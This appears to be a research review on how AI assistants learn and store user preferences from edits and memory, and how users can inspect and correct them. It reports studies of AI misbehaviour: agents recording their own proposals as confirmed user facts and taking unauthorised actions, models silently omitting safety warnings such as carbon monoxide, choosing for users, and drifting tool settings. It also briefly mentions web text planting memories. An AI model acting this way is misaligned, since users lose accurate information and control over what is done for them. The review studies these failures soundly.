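In a film-recommendation test, TRACE ended with a suitable film 73% of the time when limited to 20 recommendations and 86% when limited to 60. The best of the other methods reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback. Li and colleagues also introduced errors into the requirements that TRACE extracted from users' replies. These errors harmed TRACE less than they harmed a method that adopted every requirement at once, as long as TRACE could still detect objections reliably.

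TRACE's mathematical guarantees assume that people object to unsuitable suggestions at least some of the time. A user who wants an opener but never bothers to type one has a q of zero, so "no opener" would pass any number of tests. In that case, the assistant learns more by writing an opener and seeing whether the user keeps it, provided the user reads the draft.

These experiments create extra edits for the user and let some mistakes through. A trial that adds openers to 5% of 200 emails puts them in ten drafts. A user who dislikes openers and catches 80% of them will delete eight and send the other two. With ten drafts, the standard error of the deletion rate is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 30% but not from 70%. Halving the error would take 40 drafts.

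Experimenting may be acceptable for a preference about openers, but not for one such as "never send an email without asking me", where one trial could do serious harm. An assistant also shouldn't experiment with a preference the user has plainly stated, since the user would reasonably conclude that it hadn't listened.

### When the preference changes

Old evidence can mislead even if it was accurate at the time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) classified 77% of the preferences in its data as recurring and 13% as fading. An assistant that keeps every preference it learns would therefore be right about most of them, but it can be badly wrong about the rest.

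*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much outdated notes hurt an assistant's performance in a simulation where users' preferences reversed. After the reversal, an assistant with append-only memory, which keeps every note in use, succeeded in 13.8% of tasks, while one with no memory succeeded in 83.7%. The assistant with append-only memory kept retrieving the outdated notes because they were still about the right topic.

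Let ξ be the probability that the assistant retrieves an outdated note, η the probability that it follows the note, and b the benefit of its other, still accurate notes. Memory does more harm than good when

ξ η > b

If the assistant retrieves the outdated note in 90% of tasks and follows it in 80% of those, the note causes errors in 72% of all tasks. The notes that are still accurate would have to prevent errors in as many tasks to make up for it.

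TEPA counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts each note and stops using a note when contradictions accumulate. This prevented the harm from old notes, and TEPA succeeded in 87.2% of tasks after the reversal. Over the whole test, though, it was statistically no better than having no memory, presumably because the users' recent feedback already supplied most of what the assistant needed.

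How quickly to forget is a difficult choice. With s supporting and f contradicting observations, TEPA estimates a note's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and drops it below 0.3. A note with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions to fall that far. TEPA therefore also drops a note if recent evidence supports it less than 34% of the time. If "recent" means the last three observations, two contradictions are enough. But a user who dislikes openers and overlooks one in five will leave in at least two of any three about 10% of the time, and the assistant would then forget a preference the user still has. The faster an assistant adapts to real changes, the more it reacts to noise.

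*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that a model's notes could get worse as it kept rewriting them, because each version built on the errors of the last. Forbidding the model to overwrite old notes improved its score by 6.8 points, and also hiding those notes while it wrote new ones improved it by 26.8. TEPA moves a contradicted note to an archive without changing its text. PAHF has a model merge new feedback into the most similar existing note, so it may be more prone to this problem.

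Users don't always say when a preference has changed. Someone who has moved to a more formal company may never mention that they now want polite openers. *MemDerive* (2026) tested memory systems on many kinds of changing data, not only preferences. The systems updated 82.4% of their answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1% when the change had to be inferred from the record.

A model may also fail to act on a change it has detected. *STALE* (2026) examined 400 cases in which new information implicitly invalidated an old memory. Models that identified a memory as outdated didn't necessarily apply the update, and they readily accepted questions that assumed the old information was still true. A model's correct answer that a preference no longer holds is therefore weak evidence that it will stop using it in drafts.

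## What happens when a learned preference is applied silently

An assistant that has stored "dislikes polite openers" will normally leave the opener out of the next email without mentioning it. Users mostly want this, since an assistant that explained every choice would be tedious. The worry is about preferences that are wrong, and it rests on three premises:

1. To correct a wrong inference, a user has to know about it or see its effect.
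2. A silently applied preference can leave no visible effect, especially when it removes something.
3. The assistant checks its inferences against the user's reactions.

If all three hold, a wrong inference can persist without either the user or the assistant noticing.

### What users know and what they can see

A user can correct an inference without knowing that the assistant stored it. If the assistant leaves out an opener the user wants, the user can type it back in, and the assistant can trace that edit to the inference. The assistant could also discover the mistake by occasionally writing a draft without applying the preference. But a user who neither knows about the inference nor sees its effect has no reason to correct it.

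Users often play no part when an assistant forms a memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in four countries of the Global South. ChatGPT had formed over 95% of its memories of these users without their requesting or confirming them at the time. Some users may have found the memories later, but until then they could only infer what ChatGPT remembered from how it responded.

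A wrongly learned preference is easier to notice when it adds text than when it leaves text out. If the assistant wrongly believes that a user likes openers, every draft contains an unwanted sentence that the user can delete. If it wrongly believes that the user dislikes them, the draft starts without one and looks finished. Psychologists call people's tendency to overlook missing information "omission neglect". *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes it as surprisingly hard to overcome. *For the record*, a review of systems that draft clinical notes from recorded speech, explains that readers have to recognise what is absent to find an omission.

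Suppose the user sees the effect of a wrong preference in a given email with probability s, reacts to it with probability r, and one reaction is enough to correct it. The chance that the error survives n emails is then

(1 − s r)ⁿ

Suppose a system wrongly learns to add a sentence to a user's emails. If the user notices the sentence half the time, and deletes it half the times they notice it, there is a 0.3% chance that the error goes uncorrected through 20 emails. Now suppose the system wrongly learns to leave a sentence out. If the user notices the omission one time in ten, and adds the sentence one time in ten when they do, the chance is 82%.

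Uneven correction can bias an assistant even if its mistakes start out random. If it learns ten wrong preferences that add something to emails and ten that remove something, then after 20 emails the user will probably have corrected all of the first ten but only about two of the others. Nearly all the remaining errors would leave something out.

### How a wrong preference confirms itself

Some checks don't need the user's reactions. A coding agent can run its code, and a developer can test a model before release. But no such test exists for whether a user likes short emails, so an assistant learning this kind of preference depends on what the user does with its drafts.

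CIPHER shows what can go wrong, because when a user barely edits a draft, it treats the preference behind that draft as correct and stores it again. Gao and colleagues chose this because, if asked to explain such a small edit, the model would answer that the user had no preference, and the system would lose a correct one.

Suppose a user wants 150-word emails but rarely adds text. The table shows CIPHER's rule applied to five similar emails, with a tolerance of ten words.

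| Round | Preference used | Draft | User's reaction | Preference stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 200 words | Cuts 50 words | "Short emails" |
| 2 | "Short emails" | 100 words | Sends it unchanged | "Short emails" |
| 3 | "Short emails" | 100 words | Adds 6 words | "Short emails" |
| 4 | "Short emails" | 100 words | Sends it unchanged | "Short emails" |
| 5 | "Short emails" | 100 words | Adds a 40-word explanation | "More background" |

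The mistake starts in round 1, when the model infers from a cut to 150 words that the user generally prefers short emails. The user edits very little in the next three rounds, which looks like successful learning. Even the six added words count as confirmation because they fall within the tolerance.

The user objects in round 5, but CIPHER adds the new preference to its history without deleting the old ones. If it retrieves five preferences for the sixth email, the model must merge four phrases favouring short emails with one favouring background. If it retrieves only the preference from the most similar email, four of the five it could retrieve are wrong.

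Rounds 2 to 4 add very little evidence. Suppose a user who prefers short emails would always leave such a draft nearly unchanged, while this user does so 90% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds that the user prefers short emails by 1 / 0.9, which comes to only about 1.4 over all three. Yet the history contains four notes in favour of short emails, all resulting from a single cut.

Gao and colleagues' experiments were unlikely to expose this problem, because leaving text unedited really was a form of approval for their simulated user. With people, CIPHER would need to record which notes came from an edit and which came only from the lack of one.

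*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) measured a similar loop with personal facts. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes such as age and occupation, who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. When the agent could consult its memory, 38% of its responses in the later sessions examined carried something forward from an earlier session. Few of these responses contained a wrong fact, but the simulated users corrected only 31% of the wrong facts carried forward. For 68%, they neither corrected the fact nor declined to discuss it. The agent's summaries recorded 45% of the wrong facts again, despite instructions to record only what the user had said. At the next check, the model inferred a third of them again from the record.

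Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether each pass through the loop made the next more likely. They removed all the agent's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Users' first disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as predicted from the effect of each mention on the next message. A mention therefore had further effects through the record it left.

These results come almost entirely from simulated users, and a person would probably notice a wrong occupation sooner than a wrong belief about style. Kaneko and colleagues' users could read the wrong fact in the agent's response, but a user whose emails are too short sees only the emails, not the learned preference behind them.

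Assistants can also lose track of where a memory came from and treat their own ideas as the user's wishes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* examined two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which had made proposals that the user never took up. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user.

The proposed remedy is a separate ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The agent checks the ledger before it takes an action with consequences. With the LangMem memory system, this reduced unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for one model and from 44% to 8% for another. A ledger for email preferences could describe the note from round 1 as "inferred from one cut, followed by three drafts with little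 or no editing", which would make it obvious that the evidence for the note is weak.

Without such a record, deleting the original mistake may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape its later work, and how the agent then derives new rules from that work. Deleting the first rule leaves the new ones in place. In the example above, a user who removed the note from round 1 would still have the three copies.

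### When a wish for short answers removes a warning

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, November 2026) tests what an assistant stops telling people when it remembers something about them. It uses 100 everyday decisions on subjects such as health, money, law and safety. Each comes with one to three stored facts about the user, a question, and two or three critical points that the answer should include. In one case, the user has a portable generator and an attached garage, and asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. The answer should warn about carbon monoxide, which the question doesn't mention.

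Cahyono kept the facts and the question the same and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one version, Cahyono added one line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. In another, the user had mentioned in an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote its own notes about the user and had them available when it answered the main question.

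Two AI judges assessed 200 answers from each model in each version. A critical point counted as missing only if both judges marked it absent, and an omission counted as silent only if neither judge saw any sign in the answer that something had been left out. The table shows the share of answers missing at least one critical point.

| Model | No preference stored | Short answers preferred | Short answers preferred, silent omissions only | Notes after the anxious remark |
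|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% | 7% |

The stored preference for short answers increased omissions in all five models. Of the answers that left out a point, 78% to 96%, depending on the model, gave no sign that anything was missing. The preference also kept much of its effect when Cahyono placed it among 18 unrelated notes, as it might be in a real assistant's memory.

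Most of the increase came from answers being shorter. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across the five models, a stored preference or trait raised the chance of omitting a point by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. The models also dropped optional details more readily than critical ones, and some short answers kept the essentials. Gemini's 23-word answer about the generator included the instruction to keep it at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors, but not the reason.

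Typing "please keep it simple" into the question also led to omissions, and for DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna it led to more of them than the stored preference did. But a user who has just typed those words knows why the answer is short and can ask for the rest, while a user who said it months ago, about a different subject, may take the short answer for a complete one.

All five models turned the remark about being anxious into a note about the user in 78% to 100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna's note said that the user "gets anxious easily" and didn't mention the occasion. Omissions in later answers then rose clearly for four of the five models, but some of that rise came from having any earlier chat in memory. Compared with the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 percentage points.

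DeepSeek's written reasoning suggests how this happens. When its memory described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, 78% of its reasoning traces contained a decision to leave out specific information for the user's sake, compared with 1% without such a memory. In one case, the user was buying a house near a river. The reasoning trace included a decision to avoid numbers, and the answer left out that flood insurance usually starts only after 30 days.

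Stored preferences also led models to make choices for the user. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. When no preference was stored, the models almost never named an option without explaining the trade-off. When a preference for short answers was stored, they did this in 38% of answers for Gemini, 33% for DeepSeek, 15% for Haiku, 10% for GLM and 3% for GPT-6 Luna. For example, when asked whether to fly to Edinburgh with two young children or take the train, Gemini recommended the train in two sentences.

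Text from outside, such as a web page, can also plant a preference in an assistant's memory that the user never expressed.

### Admitting a gap and filling it

Cahyono compared two remedies in a harder version of the test. The memory described an anxious user who preferred short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. One remedy was a standing instruction to always include anything that could change the user's decision or affect their safety, money or legal position, and to mention briefly when other details had been left out.

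In the other, the model first listed one to three points the user had to know, using only the facts and the question. It then wrote the answer taking the user's preferences into account, but had to include those points and add a line saying there was more to ask about. This takes one extra call to the model.

The table gives the share of answers with a missing critical point, with the share of silent omissions in brackets.

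| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Essentials first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (54%) | 58% (5%) | 44% (3%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% (39%) | 31% (8%) | 19% (0%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% (19%) | 26% (3%) | 16% (1%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% (22%) | 26% (7%) | 17% (5%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% (18%) | 13% (2%) | 10% (1%) |

The instruction not to leave out important information mostly led the models to disclose omissions rather than avoid them. Listing the essentials first restored more of the missing content than the instruction did in every model except Haiku, where the difference was too small to tell. It also reduced how often DeepSeek chose for the user in answers about personal priorities, from 60% to 15%. Every model still left out important information more often than it did without a stored preference.

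Admitting that something was left out helps less than the table might suggest. The generator's owner can't tell from a line like "there are more details" that one of them is carbon monoxide, so they have to decide whether to ask without knowing what is at stake. Naming the missing point would solve this, but naming a short warning takes about as many words as giving it.

The study has serious limits. Cahyono worked alone, one AI model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and no expert in health, law or finance validated the lists of critical points. The five models tested were inexpensive, and stronger models may well omit fewer critical points. The two judges often disagreed about whether an answer signalled a gap, so the counts of silent omissions are rough. Cahyono also did not show that the omissions cause harm. When GPT-6 Luna generated plans of action from the answers, between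 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the assistant had remembered. A capable model can fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but whether people can do the same is still an open question.

The preferences also came from statements and remarks, never from edits. The closest case to learning from reactions was a conversation in which the user had complained twice that answers were too long, which raised omissions in every model, to between 22% and 55%. A preference for brevity learned from edits would probably have a similar effect once it was stored as the same sentence, and edits tend to overstate that preference. But nobody appears to have tested whether preferences learned from edits lead to missing warnings.

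The results also apply more to advice than to correspondence. A user who asks where to put a generator doesn't know what the answer should contain, while a user writing to Sam usually knows what the email needs to say and is more likely to notice if any of it is missing.

### The user can still edit the output

In *Remembered as Brief*, the user only reads the answer. But when an assistant drafts something for the user to send, the user can review it first, and review does catch errors. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes written by speech recognition. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. Those drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own replies, a kind of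 fault that a reader can see.

Review is less reliable than these figures suggest. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical information service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

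An audit of 50 AI-drafted notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item and six omissions. Five of the six doctors removed the invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The researchers suggest that the omissions were unimportant, because 21 of the 36 notes that doctors had written by hand for the same patients also left out the item missing from the drafts. That is a fair reason not to treat every omission as an error, but the other 15 handwritten notes included the item, so in about two in five cases a doctor working without the draft had thought it worth recording.

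Some effects of a preference never appear in anything the user reviews. When an agent uses a tool, it has to choose the tool's settings, which users seldom look at. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's private habits and then assigned them unrelated professional tasks. For example, an agent that remembers that a user skims novels might run a quick check instead of a thorough one before a large merge of product catalogues. Across eight models, these memories shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Users can't protect themselves by editing the final text, because it may look the same whichever settings the agent chose.

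### Most preferences only concern style

A wrong belief about openers does little damage, and the same is probably true of most learned preferences. The tests that show large effects also tend to be designed to find them. Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that memories from one area of life inappropriately affected answers about another in 53% of cases for the median of 18 models, but it used cases the researchers had searched for because they were likely to cause this. Neither result is an estimate of how often these effects occur in everyday use.

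These studies do show that a preference labelled as style can affect more than style. The skimmed novels were unrelated to catalogues, and "prefers short answers" was unrelated to carbon monoxide. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often worsened the problem by dropping the original context, so that a remark about private life became a general rule. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as having settings vulnerable to this kind of drift. They were able to produce it in 42 of 50 sampled flagged tools, compared with three of 50 unflagged ones. One of the settings controlled whether a software project was private or public.

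The risk therefore depends less on what a preference is about than on what it does in a particular case. A preference for brevity is almost always harmless when it cuts "I hope you are having a good week" from an email, but it is harmful when it cuts Sam's deadline to reply.

### Telling users without tiring them

If an assistant applies three preferences in each of 40 drafts a day and announces every one, the user gets 120 notices. Few people would read them for long. Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command less often after seeing many permission requests, and there is little reason to expect users to be more patient with notes about style. Constant notices could leave users worse informed than no notices would, because an important notice would look like all the others.

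An assistant could therefore apply a preference silently when it changes only tone or layout, and notify the user when it removes something they may need, chooses between options or alters an action. If one draft in 20 needs a notice, the 120 notices fall to two. The notices should also be specific, since Röttger and colleagues' general warnings had no reliable effect.

To be selective about notices, the assistant has to recognise when a preference has removed something important. It could write each draft with and without the preference and compare the two. Cahyono's method takes less work because the assistant instead lists the essentials before the preference can influence them. If the final draft is missing an item on the list, the assistant can put it back without notifying the user. It then needs to send a notice only when it can't tell whether the user wants the item, such as an explanation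 that Sam may already have heard.

A user's silence after a notice is also easy to misread. Suppose the assistant writes "I left out the background because you prefer short emails", and the user sends the email without replying to the notice. The user may agree, or may not have read it. If the assistant records the silence as consent, it counts the preference as confirmed again when the only evidence for it is still one deletion.

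## What users can inspect and correct

If an assistant announces only the preferences it classes as important, the user still needs some way to check the rest. An audit has to answer four questions:

1. What has the assistant inferred?
2. Which reactions did it infer this from?
3. Where does it apply the preference?
4. If the user changes the record, does the assistant's behaviour change?

After the user made one deletion in the email to Sam, the assistant wrote the note "dislikes polite openers". The user can read the note to see what the assistant recorded, but also needs to know that it rests on a single edit and that the assistant applies it to everyone. Deleting the note may not change the assistant's behavior. If the assistant also copies the style of recent emails, the next draft to Priya could still have no opener.

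### Notes, examples, directions and weights

How well an assistant can answer these questions depends on how it stores what it has learned.

| Form | What was inferred | From which reactions | Where it applies | Effect of changing the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text note | The user can read it | Unknown, unless the note links to the edit | Unknown, unless the note says | Usually some, but other records may have the same effect |
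| Stored drafts and edits | The user has to guess | The edits are the record | Wherever the system finds a similar request | Deleting one example leaves similar ones |
| Direction in the hidden states | Unreadable | All the conversations that went into the average | Wherever the system adds the direction | The user could weaken it or switch it off as a whole |
| Retrained weights | Unreadable | Mixed with other people's reactions | Potentially everywhere | There is no separate record to change |

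With a direction in the hidden states, a developer can remove the evidence more easily than describe the preference. Wang and colleagues' method averages the differences d from n conversations to get the direction v. If the user wants to withdraw conversation j, the new direction is

v′ = (n v − d_j) / (n − 1)

This works only if the developer kept d_j. The user still can't read v′ and would have to compare answers with and without it to find out what it does. Switching it off would also remove everything else it had captured, such as a preference for short paragraphs.

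Retraining is harder to undo. A programmer can turn Cursor's Tab model off, but can't withdraw a particular lesson from it.

### Why a readable note can mislead

Text notes do best in the table, and the case for them predates chat assistants. Starting in the 1990s, the computer scientist Judy Kay argued for "scrutable" user models, which let people see what a system has inferred about them and why, and correct it.

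Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to news and books. Their system describes a reader's interests in short phrases, such as "UK Political Scene", which the reader can add to or delete. It then scores an article c with

score(c) = w₁ s₁(c) + w₂ s₂(c) + … + w_m s_m(c)

where s₁(c) is the article's similarity to the first phrase, and w₁ is a weight that the system learns from what the reader has clicked on and ignored.

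Li and colleagues edited the profiles of 100 news readers to see whether the recommendations changed. When they added a topic, 88% of the readers got recommendations related to it, and 15% still got recommendations related to a topic after it was deleted. They expected some of these to remain because a deleted interest can overlap with one that is kept. A reader who deletes "professional football" but keeps "sports comebacks" will probably still see some football.

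The phrases are also only part of the profile, so a reader who checks only the phrases misses much of what determines the ranking. Two readers with identical phrases but different weights get different news. The formula Li and colleagues use to fit the weights doesn't exclude negative ones, so a phrase that looks like an interest could push related articles down. The system's score for ranking clicked articles above ignored ones, where guessing gives 50%, reached 77% with the learned weights but never got above 60% without them.

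Notes written by chat assistants can also mislead users by recording details that have little clear effect on the answers. In Cahyono's experiment, Gemini's notes recorded a passing remark about anxiety. Gemini left out a critical point in 16% of answers with no stored preference, and in 27% after an earlier chat without the remark. Including the remark raised that share by only about 3 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. A user who found "gets anxious" in Gemini's memory would reasonably blame the note for the missing information, but deleting it would probably restore little of that information.

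An accurate note may also have too little effect. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's measure of how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. Even after this large improvement, ChatGPT could still often record a preference without following it in its answers.

### What ChatGPT and other assistants show

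ChatGPT gives partial answers to all four questions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a "memory summary" that users can read and correct. The summary leaves out some details, including those that ChatGPT rates as less relevant and those from sources it doesn't display individually. Users may also see a list below an answer showing sources that contributed to it, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor.

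Users have less control over where ChatGPT applies a memory. They can mark a source as relevant or not relevant to an answer, and some workplace accounts can keep memory within a project. The help page doesn't describe a setting that limits a preference to one topic, such as short answers only about cooking, though users can presumably type that as an instruction.

To remove a saved memory completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies of it, such as those in a file or a connected app. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to the information but leaves the source in place. It's hard to tell from this description how the option would affect a preference for short answers, since ChatGPT can follow that preference without mentioning it.

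Deleting a memory hasn't always worked. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in July 2025 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back. The products have changed a lot since then, so this may no longer happen, but users can only find out by testing.

According to *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), Claude and Gemini offer broadly similar controls. Users of all three assistants can turn memory off, view and delete saved items, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. Turning memory off also loses the preferences a user wants to keep. A chat has to be made temporary at the start, so this option doesn't help someone who realises halfway through that the assistant shouldn't generalise from the conversation.

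Coding assistants can be easier to inspect. A programmer can open and edit Claude Code's memory files, but Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines of its memory index, so a note listed further down may have no effect. Neither text files nor a memory page can show what a company has trained into a model's weights. For example, clearing Cursor's memory doesn't change its Tab model.

People also have to find these controls to use them. Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to manage information they didn't want a prototype assistant to remember. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation, though deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete memories saved from it. All 15 had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they were probably more motivated than most users.

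### What the user said and what the system concluded

Most of what ChatGPT saves seems to stay close to what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 people's accounts and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports about the same share and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance in early 2026 that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

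A memory can be accurate and still be a poor basis for a conclusion. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extracting facts from a message, such as that the user asked for help with a note requesting sick leave, from drawing conclusions the user never stated, such as that they feel under pressure to work while ill. Learning from edits nearly always involves drawing such conclusions, for example that a user dislikes polite openers because they deleted the opener in an email to Sam.

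To find out how people react to such conclusions, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions from participants' exported ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. These were the tool's conclusions, not ChatGPT's own. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of them. In each of six categories, such as interests and relationships, each participant picked one conclusion that stood out, and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive among the rest.

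Participants were more curious than upset. They rated 166 of the 215 conclusions (77%) as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They found 22 conclusions both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 accurate but uncomfortable. They also considered 23 of the accurate conclusions not useful for the system to have.

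Several of the errors resemble those made by assistants that learn from edits. One participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. When another brainstormed for a course, the tool inferred an interest in acting. It also treated a one-off request as a habit, and the participant who had made it wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time."

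The links to the original messages helped participants decide what to do about a mistake by showing whether the tool had misread a real message or made something up. Some wanted to correct the conclusion instead of deleting it, some wanted to keep it but limit who could use it, and some wanted it to expire. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which interviewed users of AI companions, found similar wishes. One person said a week was long enough to remember a passing mood, and another disliked being treated as introverted in every situation.

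Monteiro and colleagues' study had few participants, who skewed young and knew AI well. Their accuracy ratings are also self-reported, and people can misjudge their own motives. A user may accept "prefers a formal tone" because it sounds flattering, even if they made the edits behind it for another reason.

A larger set of ratings suggests that users want to keep most memories. In a 2026 study of "memory misalignment", Jingruo Chen and colleagues asked users whether each remembered item was accurate and whether they would store it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reuses 1,079 of these judgements. Users would have stored 779 of the memories (72.2%) and rejected the other 300. The most common problem was false memory (108 cases), followed by the system inferring too much (55). Another 33 memories were too broad or too specific, and 31 applied something in the wrong context.

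*ConMem* gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague. The assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian", and three weeks later it won't recommend a steakhouse for the user's birthday. This user would notice the mistake at once, but might never have found out if the assistant had only moved steakhouses down a long list.

People can't audit a memory well if they don't know how it works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, while others thought their chats were used directly to train the model. One person, who had turned the feature on but never opened the page for managing it, complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated a memory but not which memories it has used.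 ChatGPT's list of sources now partly addresses that complaint.

### Testing a rule with examples

Users may also misunderstand where a preference applies, even when they chose the rule themselves. For example, a user who selects "Only for this task" may not be sure whether a second email about the same project counts. Some designs therefore show one example of what the rule would allow and one of what it would block before the user saves it. Tonni (2026) works out how much such a preview can reveal in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*.

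In the paper's example, someone has bought a desk to fit a temporary workspace. The assistant can reasonably consider the desk when recommending a matching shelf, but the buyer may not want it to affect recommendations for a new home. The rule for this memory has two settings. One determines whether the assistant may mention the purchase when asked. The other determines when it may use the purchase in recommendations: never, only for the same task, or for any task. Three test requests are enough to distinguish the six possible rules.

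| Mention when asked? | Use in recommendations | "What desk did I buy?" | "Suggest a shelf for this workspace" | "What should I buy for my new home?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Never | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No | Same task | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| No | Any task | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | Never | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Yes | Same task | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
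| Yes | Any task | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In the last two columns, "allowed" means that the assistant may use the desk in its answer.

Suppose the preview allows the shelf and blocks the claim that the buyer generally prefers pale wood. Four of the six rules allow the shelf. The pale-wood example doesn't narrow these down, because every rule blocks conclusions about a person's general taste. Two of the four would let the desk influence the new home and two wouldn't, so the buyer still can't tell whether it will. If the preview had shown the new-home request as blocked instead of the pale-wood claim, only the two rules that keep the desk out of the new home would have remained.

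Most possible previews are this weak. The system distinguishes 16 requests (two people × two tasks × four purposes). If the buyer wants the assistant to mention the desk when asked and use it only for the same task, the rule allows three of these requests and blocks 13. An editor could show any of 3 × 13 = 39 pairs of one allowed and one blocked request. But every possible rule blocks 12 of those 13 requests, so in 3 × 12 = 36 of the pairs, the blocked example doesn't help the buyer distinguish this rule from any other.

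None of the 39 pairs identifies the rule. Two yes-or-no answers can produce only four patterns, too few to separate six rules, so the user needs at least three tests. If the memory is a stated preference instead of a single purchase, a further setting raises the number of rules to 12, and four tests are enough. In a more complicated version, where some permissions depend on others, a fixed checklist needs six or nine tests.

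The order of the tests also matters. A program can usually search efficiently by picking the request that splits the remaining rules most evenly, but for a stated preference, two tests chosen this way leave all three recommendation settings possible. The buyer still knows nothing about the new home. Similarly, a user who previews a draft to Sam without an opener can't see how the program would write to Priya, and emails to her are where a general rule about openers would differ from a rule about Sam.

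Tonni also reports a pilot with 20 adults. Each chose how far the assistant could use the desk in recommendations and saw a weak preview of that rule. They then predicted what the assistant would do with a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure. None of those ten said the results matched what they wanted, while nine of the other ten did.

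The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, and half of them finished in 41 seconds or less. Everyone saw the same kind of preview, so the pilot can't show that the preview caused the mistakes or that a better one would prevent them. The prototype also used fixed replies, whereas a real language model might not follow the rule at all.

One way to check that is to compare real outputs, which *ConMem* does automatically before storing a memory. It writes three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where something has changed, such as the person the request concerns. It answers each request with and without the memory, and AI judges assess whether the memory changed the answer and whether the change improved it.

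The method is only modestly successful as an automatic filter. It agreed with users' decisions about what to store in 75.2% of cases, compared with 72.2% for storing everything. When wanted and unwanted memories count equally, it scored 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything. But the pairs of answers might be more useful to the user than to an AI judge. Two drafts to Priya, one written with the note about openers and one without, would show the user how the note changes the message.

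### Four ways to involve the user

Assistants could alert users to learned preferences in several ways. The assistant in the earlier example applies three preferences in each of 40 drafts a day. Suppose it works five days a week and forms five new preferences each week.

| Design | Work for the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at each use | 120 notices a day | Users stop reading them |
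| Weekly digest | One list of five items | A wrong preference can affect up to 200 drafts before the user sees it |
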